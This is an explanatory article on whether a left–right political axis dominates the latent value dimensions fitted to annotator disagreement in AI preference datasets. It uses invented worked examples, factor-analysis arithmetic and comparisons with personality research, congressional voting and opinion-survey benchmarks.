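# Does a left–right political axis dominate the value dimensions learned from annotator disagreement?

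## What is a value axis learned from disagreement, and when does it dominate?

Companies train AI chatbots partly on the judgments of paid annotators, who rate a model's responses or choose the better of two. The companies then adjust the model towards the responses annotators prefer. Annotators often disagree, for example about whether an answer should be blunt or careful, or whether a response about abortion is slanted. The usual training method averages these differences away, but some researchers keep them and summarise them with a few latent axes. These are hidden dimensions, inferred from patterns of agreement, on which each annotator and each item has a position. A latent axis that seems to reflect what people care about is a value axis, and the leading axis is the one that accounts for the most disagreement in a given dataset.

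*What Societies Are Polarized About* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) traces the practice of placing everyone on one left–right line to political science studies of the US Congress of the 1970s, where a single axis predicted votes remarkably well. For AI responses, *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) uses two public datasets that preserve each annotator's judgments. PRISM has about 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and Community Alignment has about 15,000 from five. A developer who wants a chatbot to suit people with different values would like to know whether those differences are mostly political. If they appear to be, it also matters whether politics comes first because of the annotators' own values or because the dataset contains so many political prompts.

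### From a table to an axis

In this invented example, six annotators each rate four AI responses from 1 to 7. The response about abortion leans left, and the one about immigration leans right.

| Annotator | Own politics | Abortion answer | Immigration answer | Poem | Boiling point of water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | 5 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| B | left | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | left | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
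| D | right | 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| E | right | 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| F | right | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

Anyone who gave the abortion answer a 5 gave the immigration answer a 3, and anyone who gave the abortion answer a 3 gave the immigration answer a 5. The two columns of ratings therefore give only one piece of information about each annotator, which a single number can represent. This number is the annotator's position, which is +1 for A, B and C, and −1 for D, E and F. Each item also has a loading, which measures how strongly judgments of that item depend on a person's position. The loading is +1 for the abortion answer, −1 for the immigration answer, and 0 for the other two items. Multiplying an annotator's position by an item's loading gives the amount by which their rating of that item differs from the average. The positions and loadings together make up one latent axis. The column for the annotators'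 own politics was not used to find it.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the general version for the pilot of what is now Community Notes, a scheme on X (formerly Twitter) in which volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. In the vocabulary of annotators and items, their factor model reads:

rating = overall mean + annotator intercept + item intercept + annotator position × item loading

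The overall mean is the average of all ratings, 4.5 in the table. The annotator intercept captures leniency, since some people rate everything highly. The item intercept captures how much people like an item regardless of their position, and Community Notes uses this term to decide which notes to publish. Only the last term, the product, lets two equally lenient people disagree about the same item. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that when an item's loading is large in either direction, votes on it vary a lot by viewpoint.

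Annotator C's average rating is 4.5, the same as the overall mean, so C's intercept is 0. The abortion answer averages 4, half a point below the overall mean, so its intercept is −0.5. The model predicts 4.5 + 0 − 0.5 + (1 × 1) = 5, which is the rating C gave. For F, the last term is −1 and the model predicts 3, which is also correct. A's average is 5.25, which gives an intercept of +0.75, but A is no more lenient than anyone else and simply loved the poem. With only four items per person, the leniency term captures a disagreement about something else.

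Real tables are mostly empty. Even after Wojcik and colleagues removed the least active raters and least rated notes, the average rater had judged only 38 of 7,088 notes. Their software therefore chooses the intercepts, positions and loadings that minimise the squared error on the existing ratings, with a penalty that pulls these values towards zero where ratings are few. To add a second axis, the model gives each annotator a second position and each item a second loading, then sums the two products.

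Many AI datasets record choices between two responses, and for these the standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it as follows. Each response has a hidden score, r, usually known as its reward, and the chance of a choice depends only on the gap between the scores:

probability of choosing response 1 over response 2 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

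Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. If we substitute the right-hand side of the factor model for r, the overall mean and the annotator intercept cancel, because a lenient annotator is lenient towards both responses. This leaves the difference in item intercepts plus the annotator's position times the difference in loadings. If two abortion answers have the same general appeal but loadings of +1 and −1, C picks the left-leaning one 88 per cent of the time and D picks it 12 per cent of the time. Such choices can measure a preference only if the candidate responses differ on it. If both answers leaned left to the same degree, C and D would each be at 50 per cent, and no number of choices between them would reveal that the two annotators differ.

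PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*), so its annotators do not share a set of items from which to build a table of ratings. Models for such data must estimate loadings from the text of each response. The low-rank reward models of Eldagla and colleagues do this by giving each annotator a short list of weights on shared scores derived from the text.

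### Ordering the axes, turning them and naming them

Where the table is complete, principal component analysis finds the axes directly. The analyst subtracts each column's average and looks for the weighted combination of columns along which the annotators vary most. That is the first component. The second is the combination that captures the most of the remaining variance while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on until no variance is left. (The variances are the eigenvalues of the table's covariance matrix, and a component's share is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of them all.)

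In the invented table, the abortion and immigration columns each have a variance of 1 and mirror each other exactly, so they form one component with a variance of 2. The poem column has a variance of 6 and is uncorrelated with the others. The column for the boiling point of water has no variance because nobody disagrees about it. The first component is therefore taste in poetry, with 75 per cent of the total variance of 8, and the second is politics, with 25 per cent. Subtracting each annotator's own average beforehand, to remove leniency, changes the shares to 69 and 31 per cent but not their order.

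The axes of a factor model have no such order. With two axes, each annotator and each item is a point on a plane, and the model's prediction depends only on how the points lie relative to each other. An annotator at (1, 0) and an item at (1, 1) have a dot product of 1. Turning both points by 45 degrees moves them to about (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1.41), but their dot product is still 1. Rotating all the points together therefore changes what the axes mean without changing any prediction. In the reward model of Eldagla and colleagues, stretching and skewing the axes also leaves the fit unchanged, provided the annotators' weights change to compensate.

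Researchers choose the directions of the axes by convention. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) refitted the Community Notes model with two axes and rotated them so that the first ran in the direction of greatest variance among the notes. Principal component analysis uses the same rule. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the first axis will represent a single concept, because the direction of greatest variance could run halfway between politics and trust in scientists. When two axes have nearly equal variance, a small change in the data can also greatly change the direction of the first.

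The axes don't come with names either. Calling one axis in the table "politics" was easy because the columns had headings. With real data, a researcher can choose a name by looking at which items have large loadings, as Andreou and Sirivianos did. Notes about immigration, elections, climate and vaccines divided raters strongly on their first axis, while notes about scams and cryptocurrency had loadings near zero, so they interpreted the axis as left against right. On average, though, notes about guns fell on the same side as notes about Israel and Gaza and on the opposite side from notes about climate and immigration, which is not quite what a party label would suggest.

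Outside information about the people gives a firmer test. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) estimated the politics of X accounts from the members of parliament they followed. They then tested whether an account's leaning predicted on which side of the Community Notes axis the notes on its posts would fall. For the United States, they report an area under the ROC curve of 0.822, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Across the 13 countries they studied, the axis generally lined up with left and right, but in Japan and Brazil it also tracked hostility to elites and institutions, so an axis can pass this test and still capture more than left–right politics.

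### What counts as left and right

"Left" and "right" each combine several opinions. Ibrahim and colleagues separate an economic dimension, which covers redistribution, progressive taxation and the government's responsibility for welfare and health care, from social liberalism, which covers acceptance of homosexuality, abortion, immigrants and ethnic minorities. In everyday use, "left" means favouring redistribution and being socially liberal, and "right" means the opposite, but how closely economic and social views go together varies a lot by country.

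Researchers commonly measure a person's political position in three ways. The first is self-placement, in which people place themselves on a scale from left to right or, in the United States, from liberal to conservative. The second is the party they identify with or vote for, sometimes with a score that experts give it; the scale in *Multidimensional political polarization in online social networks* (2023) runs from 0 for the extreme left to 10 for the extreme right. The third is their answers to particular policy questions, added together.

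In the United States these measures agree reasonably well. In *A political spectrograph*, Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg (2026) asked 508 people, chosen to be nationally representative, to place themselves on a slider and respond to ten policy statements. Self-placement accounted for just over 61 per cent of the variance in average policy position. The remaining differences were partly systematic. People were more moderate on policy than they had described themselves, and self-described conservatives in particular were more liberal.

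The relationship between left–right self-placement and political opinions can differ between countries. Ibrahim and colleagues left self-placement out of their statistical model so that they could use it as a check. Its correlation with their measure of social attitudes was +0.51 in the United States but −0.13 in Slovakia, where people who put themselves on the left were, if anything, more socially conservative. They attribute the reversal to the association of "left" with the former communist regime. In a dataset like PRISM, a weak correlation between the leading axis and self-placement could therefore mean that the axis is not political, or that annotators from different countries mean different things by "left-wing".

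Here, a left–right axis is a latent axis on which people's positions match an independent measure of their ideology or party. The measure must be independent because an axis built from answers about abortion and immigration will match a scale built from those same answers.

### Three meanings of "dominates"

The claim that the left–right axis dominates could mean that it accounts for the largest share of the variance. By that test it does not dominate in the invented table, where it accounts for 25 per cent of the variance and the poem accounts for 75.

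Dominance could also mean that the political axis helps most in predicting ratings the model has not seen. Researchers check this by setting some ratings aside as test data, fitting the model to the rest, and measuring how much each axis reduces the error. Suppose we hide A's rating of the abortion answer. The natural guess is the other five annotators' average, 3.8, which is wrong by 1.2. But A gave the immigration answer a 3, as B and C did, and B and C gave the abortion answer a 5. Using the political axis, we would guess 5, which is correct. Now suppose we hide A's rating of the poem instead, which was 7. A's other ratings are identical to those of B and C, who gave the poem 1 and 4, so we can't use them to predict the 7. The poem's axis has three quarters of the variance but doesn't help with prediction, because it rests on one item. With a dozen similar poems it would presumably predict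 very well, which suggests that the mix of prompts can matter a lot.

Wojcik and colleagues used only one axis, partly because adding a second reduced the error on held-out ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073. Andreou and Sirivianos, who had far more ratings, found that a second axis cut the error by 6.0 per cent and a third by 0.3 per cent. They trusted these reductions more than shares of variance, because even scrambled ratings produced a second axis that explained a large share of the variance.

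The remaining meaning of "dominate" is that the leading axis matches self-reported ideology better than any other axis does. In the table, the political axis matches the annotators' own politics perfectly and the poem's axis doesn't match them at all, so this test agrees with the prediction test. The two tests would disagree if the ratings stayed the same but the first two items were a long and a short reply to a question about cooking, the poem praised a conservative president, and A and D were conservatives, B and E liberals, and C and F neither. The length axis would still predict best, because the ratings of the two cooking replies mirror each other. The poem's axis would now match ideology, but it would still predict nothing.

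Showing that a left–right axis dominates annotator disagreement takes evidence both that the axis is political and that it matters much. A correlation with ideology shows the first, and a large share of variance or a large gain on test data shows the second, but neither kind of evidence establishes the other. The gain on test data is better evidence of importance than the share of variance.

### Why politics might come first

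Some psychologists think people differ politically on most matters. Sabin-Miller and colleagues quote John Jost and co-authors as saying that "left-right orientations permeate people's public and private lives". *Multiway Alignment of Political Attitudes* (2024) offers some support from US election surveys between 2004 and 2020, in which attitudes on seven issues and party identity became more closely aligned. Sabin-Miller and colleagues are more cautious, and suspect that much of the public has learned the liberal–conservative scale as a language for expressing views formed in some other way. If Jost is right, an annotator's politics should help predict how they judge responses about cooking or grief, as well as responses about abortion.

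A rival explanation is that the prompts contain too much politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that political content made up 65.2 per cent of the posts with proposed notes and drew 76.6 per cent of the ratings, so a political axis in Community Notes was to be expected. Opinion surveys have a similar weakness. When Ibrahim and colleagues compared two survey programmes covering the same country, the profiles of what divided its people correlated at only 0.17, against 0.49 for two rounds of the same programme. Some of the divisions that surveys find in a country therefore reflect the choice of questions. If this explanation is right, the political axis should shrink or vanish once researchers remove the politically contested prompts.

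The choice of candidate responses and annotators could also produce the result. If the responses differ almost only in political slant, annotators' choices can reveal only their preferences about slant. The choices may not show a real political division among annotators if all the responses lean the same way. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) finds that a disproportionate share of Community Notes ratings comes from a small group of contributors who are much more politically polarised than the rest. Annotators like these could give a dataset a strong left–right axis that a broader sample would not.

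These explanations can all be partly true. Refitting the axes without the political prompts would help distinguish the first two, but it could not rule out the third, because the same annotators would still be choosing among the same kinds of answers.

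## How does the mix of prompts decide which axis comes first?

Two teams could recruit the same annotators and still find different leading axes because one team used more political prompts. To see how large this effect can be, suppose the prompts fall into two blocks. Judgments in the political block depend on an annotator's political position, and judgments in the everyday block depend on taste in style, such as a liking for short, plain answers. Assume for now that political position and taste are unrelated.

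### Two blocks of prompts

Principal component analysis ranks axes by their eigenvalues, the variance among annotators along each axis. If we first rescale each prompt's judgments to a variance of 1, an axis with an eigenvalue of 5 carries as much variance as five prompts.

Take a block of m prompts whose judgments correlate with each other at ρ. (Where liberals rate one item high and another low, we flip the sign of one of them, so that the correlation is positive.) To score an annotator on the block's axis, we add up their m judgments and divide by √m. The division makes the squared weights sum to 1, as principal component analysis requires of every axis. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances in it, here m variances of 1 and m(m − 1) covariances of ρ. Dividing the scores by √m divides their variance by m, so:

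leading eigenvalue = [m + m(m − 1)ρ] / m = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The leading eigenvalue ranges from 1, the same as for a single prompt, when the judgments are unrelated to m when they are identical. For any ρ above zero, it grows with the length of the block, while the block's other eigenvalues stay at 1 − ρ. If the correlations vary around an average of ρ, the formula gives a minimum for the leading eigenvalue. Since the two blocks are unrelated, the axes of the whole table are the axes of the blocks, and the first comes from the block with the larger leading eigenvalue.

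The following numbers are invented. There are 200 prompts, with ρ = 0.30 among political prompts and ρ = 0.10 among everyday ones. The last two columns give the share of the variance in all ratings that each axis could predict if we knew every annotator's exact position on it.

| Political prompts out of 200 | Political eigenvalue | Taste eigenvalue | Predictable from politics | Predictable from taste |
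|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 36.7 | 8.9 | 18% | 4% |
| 60 | 18.7 | 14.9 | 9% | 7% |
| 50 | 15.7 | 15.9 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 3.7 | 19.9 | 1.5% | 9.5% |

The annotators hold the same views in every row. With 120 political prompts, the political axis leads by four to one, and with 10 it trails by five to one. The order flips when about 25 per cent of the prompts are political. For a long list of prompts, this threshold equals the everyday correlation divided by the sum of the everyday and political correlations, here 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30). If the political prompts correlated at only 0.15, they would need to make up 40 per cent of the list.

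The political axis explains 30 per cent of the variance in political ratings and none in everyday ratings, so its average gain on test data also depends on what share of the test ratings are political. Reporting the gain separately for political and everyday prompts would avoid this.

The mix matters even more when each annotator judges few prompts. If an annotator judges only 20 prompts and 12 are political, those 12 answers can predict about 25 per cent of the variance in one more political judgment. If only one is political, the figure drops to 9 per cent.

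### Looser assumptions

Politics may also have a weak effect on everyday prompts. Suppose it explains 4 per cent of the variance in each everyday judgment, while taste still explains 10 per cent. Suppose also that liberals prefer the plainer answer about as often as conservatives do, so the effects of politics and taste are uncorrelated across prompts. Each axis's eigenvalue is then roughly the sum of the shares of variance it explains across all prompts. With only 10 political prompts, the political eigenvalue rises from 3.7 to about 11 because the 190 everyday prompts each add a small amount. Taste still leads with 19.9, but politics now overtakes it at 17 per cent political prompts instead of 25.

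Political position and taste may be correlated, for example because both vary with age or education. If the correlation is 0.3, it makes little difference when 120 of the prompts are political, but with only 50 political prompts the leading axis runs almost exactly halfway between the two traits. An annotator's position on the axis then correlates at 0.79 with each trait. A researcher who checked the axis only against self-reported ideology would find a strong match and call it political, even though it matches taste equally well.

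Contested prompts may also get more spread-out ratings, with many 1s and 7s. Rescaling every prompt to a variance of 1 removes this difference, but analysts often skip that step. Each block's eigenvalue is then multiplied by the variance of its ratings. If the standard deviation of political ratings is 1.5 times that of everyday ratings, the political multiplier is 2.25 times the everyday one, and the political axis comes first with 25 of 200 prompts. Divisive prompts also count for more when annotators choose between two responses, because an evenly split choice has a variance of 0.25, while one that splits 90 to 10 has a variance of 0.09. In the factor models that researchers fit to sparse tables, prompts with many ratings have extra influence because every rating adds to the squared error.

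### What should happen when the political prompts go

These assumptions lead to different predictions about a topic holdout, in which researchers remove the political prompts before fitting the axes. The table below, again with invented numbers, starts from 120 political and 80 everyday prompts and shows what is left after the political ones are removed.

| Assumption | First axis | Second axis | Closest match to political position |
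|---|---|---|---|
| Politics affects only political prompts | taste, 8.9 | noise, 0.9 | none |
| Politics explains 4% of everyday judgments | taste, 8.9 | politics, 4.1 | second axis, 0.89 |
| Politics explains 15% of everyday judgments | politics, 12.8 | taste, 8.8 | first axis, 0.97 |
| Politics and taste correlate at 0.3 | taste, 8.9 | noise, 0.9 | first axis, 0.28 |

Politics leads by a wide margin under all four assumptions before the removal, so we can't distinguish between them using the full dataset. If left and right permeate most of life, the result after the removal should look like the third row, where politics stays first because it explains more of the everyday judgments than taste does. If politics leads only because the dataset contains too many political prompts, the result should look like the first row.

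The rows in between are easy to misread. Under the 4 per cent assumption, a researcher who looked only at the leading axis would conclude that the political axis had disappeared, although it is still the second axis. Under the last assumption, the leading axis is taste, but it correlates weakly with ideology, so the researcher could mistake it for a faint political axis.

Failing to remove every political prompt can also produce what looks like a real political influence on the everyday prompts. If a keyword filter misses 10 of the 120 political prompts, those 10 form an axis with an eigenvalue of 3.7, close to the 4.1 that a weak influence on all 80 everyday prompts would produce. The loadings would distinguish the two cases, because the leftover axis would load on the 10 missed prompts, while a real influence would load weakly on all 80 everyday prompts.

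### The same problem in personality research

Psychologists faced this problem long before chatbots. They ask people to rate themselves or others on many traits and use factor analysis to reduce the ratings to a few broad dimensions. In *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, Peabody and Goldberg (1989) treat the selection of traits as by far the most important influence on those dimensions.

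Their best evidence concerns a list of 35 rating scales that the psychologist Raymond Cattell published in 1947 and that many later studies reused. Peabody and Goldberg sorted 571 common trait words by meaning and chose 57 scales to represent them. In the same proportions, Cattell's list would have had about seven scales for conscientiousness and self-control and about two for emotional stability. It had two for the first and six for the second. In studies using Cattell's scales, conscientiousness accounted for 8 per cent of the variance on average and emotional stability for 12. With the 57 representative scales and a similar range of people to rate, the figures were 14 and 4 per cent. With Cattell's scales, then, the over-represented trait moved ahead of the under-represented one, much as politics moves ahead of taste in the invented example.

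Selection also changed what one factor meant. Cattell had replaced ratings of intelligence with an intelligence test, and later studies dropped the test. The few remaining scales about being cultured or polished then helped define a factor that researchers named Culture. When Peabody and Goldberg put ratings of intelligence back in, the factor looked like Intellect, and most of the Culture scales belonged more with conscientiousness. A political axis could get its name in the same way if a dataset had many prompts about abortion and few about, say, how far to trust experts.

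Researchers in Cattell's tradition call an extreme form of the problem a "bloated specific". *Maladaptive Variants of Adaptive Traits and Bloated Specific Factors* defines it as an artificial factor that appears when one facet of a broader trait is over-represented. In 23 of the paper's 25 sets of analyses, over-represented items split off from their broad trait and formed a separate factor. *Self-pathology, the five-factor model, and bloated specific factors* used the same mechanism to question earlier findings that problems with the sense of self lie outside the five standard personality traits, since including many closely related scales is enough to produce a separate factor.

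Near-duplicate prompts could narrow a political axis to a single issue. Suppose that 60 of the 120 political prompts in the example were variations on one question about abortion, correlating at 0.6 with each other and at 0.3 with the rest. Nearly three quarters of the leading axis's squared weights would then fall on the abortion prompts. The axis would still match party and ideology quite well, but it would mostly measure views on abortion.

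High correlations between items don't prove that the items are redundant, however. Items that measure a narrow trait well should also correlate highly, as Ferrando and Morales-Vives (2023) note in *Is it quality, is it redundancy, or is model inadequacy?*. They test instead whether two items still correlate after accounting for the common factor, as reworded copies of the same question would. This test can miss redundant pairs when there are only a few, because the fitting procedure raises the pair's loadings until little correlation is left over.

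The strongest evidence that item selection has limited influence comes from Saucier (1997), *Effects of Variable Selection on the Factor Structure of Person Descriptors*. 700 adults rated themselves on 500 familiar adjectives, and another 201 people each rated an acquaintance. Saucier compared the factors from all 500 words with those from narrower selections of as few as 239. Wider selections added factors for attractiveness and very undesirable qualities. But when Saucier extracted only three factors, which corresponded roughly to extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, they were almost the same every time, with correlations of 0.95 or higher between selections.

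This is less of a contradiction than it may seem, because Saucier measured whether the same factors appeared in each selection, regardless of which was largest. The two-block example also has the same two axes with 120 political prompts as with 10, and only their order changes. Saucier's selections also came from the same 500 words, and each kept plenty of words for all three factors, so they varied far less than a dataset whose share of political prompts fell from 60 per cent to 5 per cent.

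Saucier also explains why psychologists work with adjectives. The number of possible questionnaire sentences is practically infinite, so nobody can draw a representative sample of them, whereas a dictionary is finite. Prompts pose the same sampling problem because they are sentences too. The closest thing to a dictionary of prompts would be a log of what people ask chatbots. A leading axis found with prompts sampled from such a log would at least describe disagreement in ordinary use.

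The first axis depends on who is being rated as well as which traits are on the list. When Peabody and Goldberg's students rated only people they liked, agreeableness accounted for 13 per cent of the variance, and when they rated only people they disliked, it accounted for 11 per cent. With both groups combined, it accounted for 23 per cent, because the ratings covered the full range from warm to cold. The range of annotators' politics should have a similar effect. In the two-block example, doubling the variance in political position by recruiting more people from both ends would raise the correlation among political prompts from 0.30 to 0.46. Politics would then be the first axis if at least about 18 per cent of the prompts were political.

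### How party polarisation can hide other axes

Political scientists have a related dispute over votes in the US Congress. Roll-call scaling uses legislators' recorded votes to give each legislator a position, placing those who vote alike close together. Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed the best-known method, W-NOMINATE. In recent Senates, a single axis accounts for most votes and a second adds almost nothing. The usual interpretation is that senators' preferences now lie along one liberal–conservative line.

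Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), in *Polarization and Ideology*, tested that reading on simulated legislatures, where they knew the true number of dimensions. Each legislature had 101 members, split between two parties, whose preferences varied along between one and 20 policy dimensions. The parties' average preferences differed by D within-party standard deviations on up to four dimensions and were the same on the rest. In each vote, members tended to choose whichever of two randomly placed options was closer to their own preferences. The simulation had no party leaders or pressure to vote with the party. Aldrich and colleagues then ran W-NOMINATE on 525 votes from each legislature.

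When the parties did not differ, a single axis fitted as well as it does in the real Senate only if there were one to three true dimensions. As the gap between the parties (D) grew, the results looked increasingly one-dimensional, even when there were 15 dimensions. A gap of 3 was enough to bring the figures into the range of the real Senate. According to Aldrich and colleagues, the Senate of 1959–60, perhaps the least polarised since the war, had a gap of about 3 or 4.

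The reason is a correlation that exists only between the parties. With two parties of equal size and a variance of 1 within each, the gap adds D²/4 to the variance of every dimension on which they differ. Any two of those dimensions then correlate across the whole chamber at:

(D²/4) / (1 + D²/4)

For D = 3 this correlation is 0.69, although the two are unrelated within each party. If the parties differ by this much on four dimensions out of 15, the variance is 10 along the direction from one party to the other and 1 along every direction at right angles to it. The scaling procedure finds the party direction easily, and the remaining disagreements look like noise.

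A single axis can therefore mean that legislators have one underlying ideology, or only that two parties disagree about several unrelated issues. Aldrich and colleagues note that civil rights and abortion once lay outside the main axis of congressional voting and became part of it when the parties took opposite sides. In the second case, *left* and *right* would name whatever divides the parties at the time.

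Aldrich and colleagues' remedy is to scale each party separately. In their simulations, this nearly recovered the true number of dimensions, even when the parties were far apart. When they applied it to the Senate from 1945 to 2010, they found no trend towards a single dimension within either party. The method assumes that votes which split a party come up at random, and its results would be misleading if the differences within parties were merely noise. They accept that one or two axes predict a great deal of voting, and argue only that a good summary may hide how many separate disagreements produced the votes.

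*The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered* reaches a similar conclusion by splitting up the votes instead of the legislators. It finds that a single dimension appears in the votes of a whole Congress, but several usually appear when researchers examine one major bill or policy area at a time.

### From senators to annotators

The simulated legislators had no party leaders and no seats to lose, so they can still be compared with annotators, who also have neither. The argument requires two camps that are far apart on several issues. Andreou and Sirivianos, who cite the work on Congress as a warning for Community Notes, measured whether its raters form such camps. They used a coefficient for which values above 0.555 indicate two separate peaks. On the left–right axis, it was 0.378 across all raters but 0.597 among those with at least 50 ratings. Part of this difference arises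 because the model pulls raters with few ratings towards the middle. On their second axis, which they interpret as trust in institutions, even the most active raters formed a continuous spread.

Those raters volunteered to judge disputed posts. Paid annotators are probably less divided, and a smaller gap has much less effect. At D = 1, the correlation between two unrelated issues is only 0.2. An international pool like PRISM's also has no shared pair of parties to produce the camps. The comparison is closest for American annotators judging American controversies. Even where camps exist, they don't necessarily hide everything else, since Andreou and Sirivianos found their second axis once their model allowed for one.

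The larger difference is that roll-call votes are almost all about public policy, whereas annotators also judge recipes, poems and advice about difficult colleagues. Polarisation can make opinions on abortion, immigration and taxes more correlated, so that a smaller share of political prompts is enough to make politics the first axis. It doesn't make judgements on everyday prompts more correlated unless the political camps also differ in taste. If they do, taste will be correlated with politics across the whole pool of annotators, even if the two are unrelated within each camp, and some of the disagreement about style will appear on the political axis.

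Where annotators have reported their politics, researchers can apply the same remedy by fitting the axes separately for liberals and conservatives. The political axis should shrink within each group whether or not annotators form distinct camps, because each group covers a narrower range of positions. In the two-block example, splitting a bell-shaped spread of annotators at the political midpoint lowers the correlation among political prompts from 0.30 to about 0.13 within each group. It would be more informative to find new axes within the groups that the combined fit missed and that improve predictions on test data.

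## How much disagreement in opinion surveys runs from left to right?

The two-block example used an invented correlation of 0.30 between political judgments. Opinion surveys provide real correlations, because pollsters ask thousands of people the same questions and record each person's answers. The more strongly people's political opinions correlate, the fewer political prompts a dataset needs before a left–right axis comes first.

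### Two benchmarks made from polls

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a benchmark that compares language models' answers with those of Americans. Its questions come from 15 surveys that the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, ran between 2017 and 2021. The respondents came from Pew's American Trends Panel of about 10,000 US adults, many of whom take part repeatedly. Pew's staff follow national and world affairs and choose issues that matter to the public, the media and policymakers. Santurkar and colleagues selected surveys on a wide range of subjects. The 1,498 multiple-choice questions cover guns and race, but also voice assistants, organic vegetables and whether people trust their spouse with money.

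The share of these questions that are politically contested depends on which topics one counts. Santurkar and colleagues sorted the questions by topic, with 73 under guns, 19 under immigration, 4 under abortion and 112 under political issues. Because one question can have several labels, that makes at most 208 questions, or 14 per cent of the total. Adding discrimination, gender and sexuality, and the economy and inequality raises the maximum to 35 per cent. Topic labels are a rough guide, though. One of the gun questions is about how many of the guns in a person's home are kept loaded, which is a matter of fact rather than opinion. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers would be a better measure of how contested a question is.

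Researchers can calculate that gap because OpinionQA draws on individual answers, along with each respondent's party and self-placement on a five-point scale from very conservative to very liberal. The same information would let them fit latent axes and check whether the leading one is political. But each survey had its own questions and a different set of 2,524 to 10,221 respondents, so a correlation between a question about guns from April 2017 and one about family life from summer 2019 can come only from panellists who took both surveys. Fitting axes within a single survey avoids this problem, but then the result depends largely on the survey's topic, and the gun survey would probably produce an axis about guns.

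GlobalOpinionQA covers more countries but contains less information about individuals. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They took 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, an academic survey of at least 1,200 adults per participating country. They then used a language model to sort the questions into 17 topics, and most ended up under "politics and policy" or "regions and countries". This makes the collection more political than OpinionQA, but many of the questions do not necessarily divide left from right, such as one about whether the economic problems of Greece and Italy threaten the respondent's own country.

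For each question, GlobalOpinionQA gives only the percentage of people in each country who chose each answer. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that this hides a lot of variation within countries.

### Why percentages can't reveal axes between people

A latent axis summarises correlations between people's answers, so nobody can work out an axis between individual Americans from the percentage who gave each answer. In two of the questions that Durmus and colleagues discuss, 41 per cent of Americans chose a strong economy over a good democracy, and about 31 per cent said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. If the same Americans answered both questions, these percentages would allow a correlation between the two answers as low as −0.56, if nobody gave both, or as high as +0.80, if everyone who disapproved of sex outside marriage also chose the economy.

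Percentages from many countries do allow researchers to fit an axis, but it is an axis between countries. The covariance between two questions, across everyone in the sample, has two parts:

total covariance = covariance between country averages + average covariance within countries

The percentages determine only the first part. Suppose two countries are the same size, and each of two policies has 60 per cent support in the first country and 40 per cent in the second. Support for the two policies is perfectly correlated across countries, but the covariance between the country averages is only 0.01, while each answer has a total variance of 0.25. The correlation across individuals could be anything from −0.6 to +1, depending on how the two answers are related within each country.

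*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) uses GlobalOpinionQA to check whether a reward model trained for one country ranks the possible answers by their popularity there. Percentages are enough for that, but researchers need the individual interviews behind the benchmark to find the axes along which people differ.

### When every question is political

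The Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of US voters, does have individual answers. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, used it to place language models and voters on the same scale. They took 46 questions from the 2022 survey, which about 60,000 people had answered. The questions covered eight areas: abortion, climate change, government spending, gun control, healthcare, immigration, policing and a miscellaneous group. In their principal component analysis, the first component explained 32 per cent of the variation.

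People who called themselves strong Republicans averaged about +4.2 on this component, and strong Democrats averaged about −3. Party identification is an independent measure, so this is good evidence of a left–right axis. It doesn't show whether political disagreement outranks other kinds, because all 46 questions were political and an axis of taste in humour or writing style could not have appeared.

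If Aldahoul and colleagues gave every question equal variance, the first component's 32 per cent share of the variance corresponds to an eigenvalue of about 14.7 (32 per cent of 46 questions). By the eigenvalue formula, the average correlation between questions is then at most about 0.30, which happens to match the invented example.

A correlation of that size still allows people to hold a broad mix of liberal and conservative views. Aldahoul and colleagues scored each conservative answer +1 and each liberal answer −1, then calculated the variance of each person's 46 scores. The variance is 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of conservative answers, so it is 0 for someone who always takes the same side and 1 for someone who splits evenly. The median voter's variance was 0.79, which corresponds to taking one side on about 73 per cent of the questions and the other on the rest. Strong partisans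 averaged 0.61, equivalent to a split of about 81 to 19.

A position in the middle of a left–right axis is hard to interpret. Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, argues that citizens' ideology scores measure how often their preferred policies are liberal or conservative, and that researchers wrongly read the scores as summaries of what those policies are. Someone who wants to ban all private guns and end all immigration could get the same score as someone who wants modest limits on both.

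### How much of an opinion is ideology?

The suspicion that most people's political opinions are only loosely connected is much older than these surveys. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse used the word "constraint" for how well one of a person's attitudes predicts the others. He found little of it in the American public outside a small, politically sophisticated minority. As Sabin-Miller and colleagues recount, he called most citizens "remarkably innocent" of the familiar ideologies. His evidence was that answers to different questions correlated weakly and many people answered the same question differently when interviewers returned.

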